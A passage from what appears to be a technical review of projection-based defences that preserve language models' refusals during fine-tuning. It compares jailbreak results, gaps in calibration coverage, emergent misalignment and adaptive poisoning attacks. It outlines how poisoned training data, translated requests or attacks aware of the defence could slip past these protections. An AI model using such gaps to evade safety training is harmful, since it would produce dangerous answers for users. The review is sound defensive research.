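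Even a small uncovered part of an input can matter, because the change grows with that part's length. If calibration covers 90% of an input's squared length, the uncovered part has √0.1, or about 32%, of the input's length. In Kim and colleagues' experiments with WSR-Tune, the protected directions covered 53% of the squared length of activations on new safety examples, so the uncovered part would have about 69% of the length. WSR-Tune isn't a full null-space method, so this figure is only a rough guide to the scale.

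The amount of harm depends on the fine-tuning data. Training on mathematics problems has little tendency to lower the refusal output along the third coordinate. Training on harmful examples that share this coordinate does tend to lower it, because the projector has blocked the other ways to reduce refusal. The worst case is therefore one in which the poisoned training data and the later requests share a feature that the calibration prompts lack. For example, the projector might be estimated from English prompts, while the harmful training examples and later requests are in another language.

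It is hard to know in advance whether a calibration set is broad enough. Ponkshe and colleagues found that activations for two harmful datasets were sometimes no more similar to each other than activations for harmful prompts were to those for mathematics. A calibration set of harmful prompts may therefore not cover the directions that other harmful prompts use.

### How far the test prompts differed

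Most of these methods have been tested on new prompts, but the prompts are often close relatives of the ones used for estimation.

| Method | Source of the protected directions | Main safety test | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AsFT | Two sets of weights | Unseen harmful requests | Two, without figures |
| SaLoRA | 70% of AdvBench | The other 30% | One, on AdvBench requests |
| GuardSpace | 520 harmful prompts | Unseen harmful requests | None in the main experiments |
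| CWAC | Harmful prompts that the model refuses | Unseen harmful requests | Left to future work |
| SPF | One vague request and its refusal | HEx-PHI | Eight |

SaLoRA's main test, on AdvBench, is the narrowest. AdvBench consists mostly of short, direct instructions in English, so the requests Li and colleagues held out resemble the ones they used for calibration. The test does show that the protection extends beyond the exact calibration prompts.

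The SaLoRA paper also tested a jailbreak called GCG, which searches for text that makes a model comply when added to a request. The search ran for 1,000 steps on Vicuna and Llama-2, and the resulting 128-token string was added to AdvBench requests given to fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. SaLoRA's rate of harmful answers was similar to the original model's and clearly lower than that of ordinary LoRA or Safe LoRA. The string did change the input, but the requests came from the same collection as the calibration prompts. The attack was also designed for other models. If it rarely worked on the original Llama-3.1, a similar rate after fine-tuning would be weak evidence of protection against a stronger attack.

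Zhang and colleagues tested GuardSpace on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful instructions from Qi and colleagues that was not used in calibration. The attack success rate stayed near its lowest level through eight epochs of training with the projector, but rose above 20% after six or seven epochs without it. Calibrating on different collections gave similar results. Together, these findings are good evidence that the protection extends to new requests of the same general form.

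Another of their tests gives less evidence about new prompts, because both the calibration data and the test prompts came from AdvBench. They deleted up to 1,024 of the components that GuardSpace ranks as least important for harmful prompts, without further training. ASR stayed between 1.8% and 5.2%, whereas it rose sharply when they deleted the smallest components of the unmodified weights. The ranking clearly identifies what the model needs to stay safe on AdvBench, but a component that matters only for other harms would also rank low.

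It is harder to tell how separate the data were for CWAC. To assess safety, Peng and colleagues combined all of JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench with 100 examples from each of 14 BeaverTails categories. They drew the harmful training examples in the poison-ratio test from the same collection. They describe the final test prompts as unseen, which rules out exact repeats but not close similarity. They acknowledge that they mainly tested explicit harmful requests, and that advanced jailbreaks and subtler violations need further work.

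Yang and colleagues report that AsFT withstood the jailbreaks ArtPrompt, which hides words in pictures made of text characters, and DRA, which disguises a request and gets the model to reconstruct it. Without attack success rates, we can't compare AsFT with the original model or with other defences.

None of these five methods seems to have a published test in a language other than English. A translated request could produce inputs outside a null-space method's calibration span. SPF instead protects output-side directions taken from an English refusal. A refusal in Thai uses different words, so its gradient may have different leading directions from the ones SPF protects.

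### Jailbreaks after fine-tuning with SPF

SPF has the most detailed jailbreak results. Zhang, Ma and colleagues trained three models on database queries for five epochs, then attacked them with HEx-PHI requests, either plainly worded or rewritten by one of eight jailbreak methods. SPF's only safety example is a stock refusal, so the estimation and test data did not overlap. Each cell gives the attack success rate before fine-tuning, after ordinary fine-tuning and after fine-tuning with SPF. The averages are calculated from the individual results.

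| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.5% / 28.5% / 0.0% | 23.6% / 34.5% / 4.2% | 12.1% / 27.0% / 1.5% |
| GCG | 21.6% / 58.8% / 5.2% | 69.8% / 92.2% / 10.4% | 59.2% / 85.3% / 7.5% |
| DRA | 73.5% / 100% / 17.6% | 92.5% / 100% / 16.4% | 83.0% / 100% / 10.6% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 36.6% / 100% / 12.9% | 96.9% / 100% / 33.6% | 82.7% / 100% / 25.8% |
| Average of all eight | 23.8% / 63.2% / 5.8% | 72.0% / 88.8% / 14.6% | 59.7% / 81.2% / 9.5% |

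SPF made the models much more resistant to jailbreaks than they were before fine-tuning. On Mistral, the average jailbreak success rate was 72.0% before any fine-tuning and 14.6% after training with SPF. Teaching a model to write database queries shouldn't make it harder to trick, so the improvement fits the earlier explanation that SPF amounts to extra refusal training. If so, the untested risk of over-refusal may be greatest for harmless requests that use the elaborate role-play or unusual formatting found in many jailbreaks.

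Ordinary fine-tuning raised the success rates of different attacks by strangely uniform factors. On Mistral, six of the eight jailbreaks stayed below 100% success after fine-tuning, and all six rose to 1.32 times their original rates. On Qwen, the same six all rose to 1.44 times their original rates. On Llama, four very different attacks rose by factors between 2.72 and 2.74. Separate attacks should respond less uniformly, and the paper doesn't explain why they didn't. SPF's results don't show this pattern, but they come from the same table, so an independent replication would be valuable.

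The paper calls these attacks adaptive. Some of them, such as PAIR, do revise a prompt in response to the target model's answers, but none is adapted to the defence, because none uses knowledge of how SPF works. The paper also doesn't specify whether the researchers repeated GCG's search for each fine-tuned model. Reusing a string found for the original model would be a weaker test.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues also compared SPF's results with different safety examples. They kept these examples separate from HEx-PHI, so the comparison tests new requests. Refusals tied to one category of harm did not always protect against the others, but refusals of vague requests worked across all categories.

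This suggests that a stock refusal generalises better than information about a particular harm. But the examples differ in both the request and the wording of the refusal. Pairing every request with the same refusal would show which of the two matters.

Kim and colleagues also tested WSR-Tune against jailbreaks, but they report those results only as part of an average, so it's unclear whether the protection held equally well for each attack.

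### Behaviour other than refusal

A subspace estimated from refusals may not include the directions that matter for honesty. Suppose the gradient of the refusal loss is (1, 0, 0) and the gradient of a loss for honest answers is (0, 1, 0). If the task gradient is (0, −1, 1), its dot product with the refusal gradient is zero, so SPF would leave the step unchanged even though it increases the honesty loss. To prevent this, the trainer would have to know that honesty was at risk and estimate a direction for it.

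SafeAnchor's three-part safety score is broader than most, but refusals could keep it high even if truthfulness fell. SafeAnchor also calibrates on helpful answers, so a good result would not show that a subspace based only on refusals protects truthfulness or prevents social bias.

Emergent misalignment is a harder case. A model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, starts to give malicious or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. Many of these questions are harmless and should get a good answer, not a refusal. By design, a null-space method lets fine-tuning change how the model processes such questions, so it could preserve every refusal while the model learned to give dangerous advice to someone asking how to save money.

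In Springer and colleagues' experiments, training on bad medical or financial advice also made models answer AdvBench requests more harmfully, so protecting refusals might block some of the effects of such training. But those experiments did not include a projection defence, and none of the refusal-based methods described here seems to have a published test on emergent misalignment.

Concept ablation fine-tuning applies a projection to this problem directly. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced it in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025). They use interpretability tools such as sparse autoencoders to find directions in the model's activations that correspond to unwanted concepts. With those directions in the columns of U, they replace each activation h during training with

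$$h' = (I-UU^{T})\,h.$$

For example, if the unwanted direction is (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The same projection applies to the gradient that flows back through the layer. Even if the model could fit the insecure code more easily by increasing the first coordinate, the earlier layers would receive no signal to do so, because the projection deletes that coordinate before it can affect the loss. Training therefore has to fit the code without relying on the unwanted concept. Afterwards, the trainer removes the projection and the model runs normally.

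In experiments on emergent misalignment, the method reduced misaligned answers about tenfold without reducing performance on the training task. It needed no examples of the misaligned answers in the training data, which helps when nobody knows which questions will reveal the problem. But someone still has to recognise the unwanted concept among the directions, and the model may also represent that concept along directions the projection does not remove.

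Concept ablation tries to stop training from using a concept. This is nearly the reverse of a null-space defence such as GuardSpace, which tries to preserve the model's existing response to certain inputs. Success with one is therefore weak evidence that the other will work. A trainer might want both, but their combined effect on refusals, honesty and task performance is unknown.

A software agent can cause harm without writing any harmful text, for example by running a command that deletes files or sends private data. The dangerous instruction may also be hidden in a web page the agent reads rather than in the user's request. Lists of harmful questions contain neither the commands nor the surrounding context, so a subspace estimated from them may miss both. The main tests of AsFT, SaLoRA, GuardSpace, CWAC and SPF measure written answers and don't include tool use.

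### Attackers who know the defence

Zhang, Ma and colleagues explicitly assume an attacker who can upload a dataset to a company's fine-tuning service but can't change the model, the loss or the optimiser. The company runs SPF on every job. The tests of AsFT, GuardSpace and CWAC on poisoned data are useful as tests of security only under a similar assumption, because an attacker who controlled the training could leave the defence out.

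None of these methods can secure a model whose weights are public, because anyone can download the weights and fine-tune them without the projection. The protection also doesn't carry over to later rounds of training. When Li and colleagues save a SaLoRA adapter, for example, they multiply the projector into one of its matrices, which keeps the file small but doesn't limit what later training can change. For open models, the methods are useful mainly to people who want to keep their own fine-tuning from accidentally weakening refusals.

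In the fine-tuning service setting, the main experiments on AsFT, SaLoRA, GuardSpace, CWAC and SPF include no attacker who knows the defence and selects training data to get around it. The harmful examples came from public collections that researchers had compiled for other purposes. Nobody chose them to exploit gaps in a calibration set, a remaining conflict in SPF's projection or the matrices that CWAC leaves free.

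An average over ordinary harmful data can hide a weakness that a determined attacker would look for. A stronger evaluation would give a separate team full knowledge of the defence but let them only upload data, then report the worst safety failure they caused and how many attempts they made. It would also test whether keeping the calibration prompts secret helps, which a provider could easily do, although an attacker might guess the prompts from public datasets.
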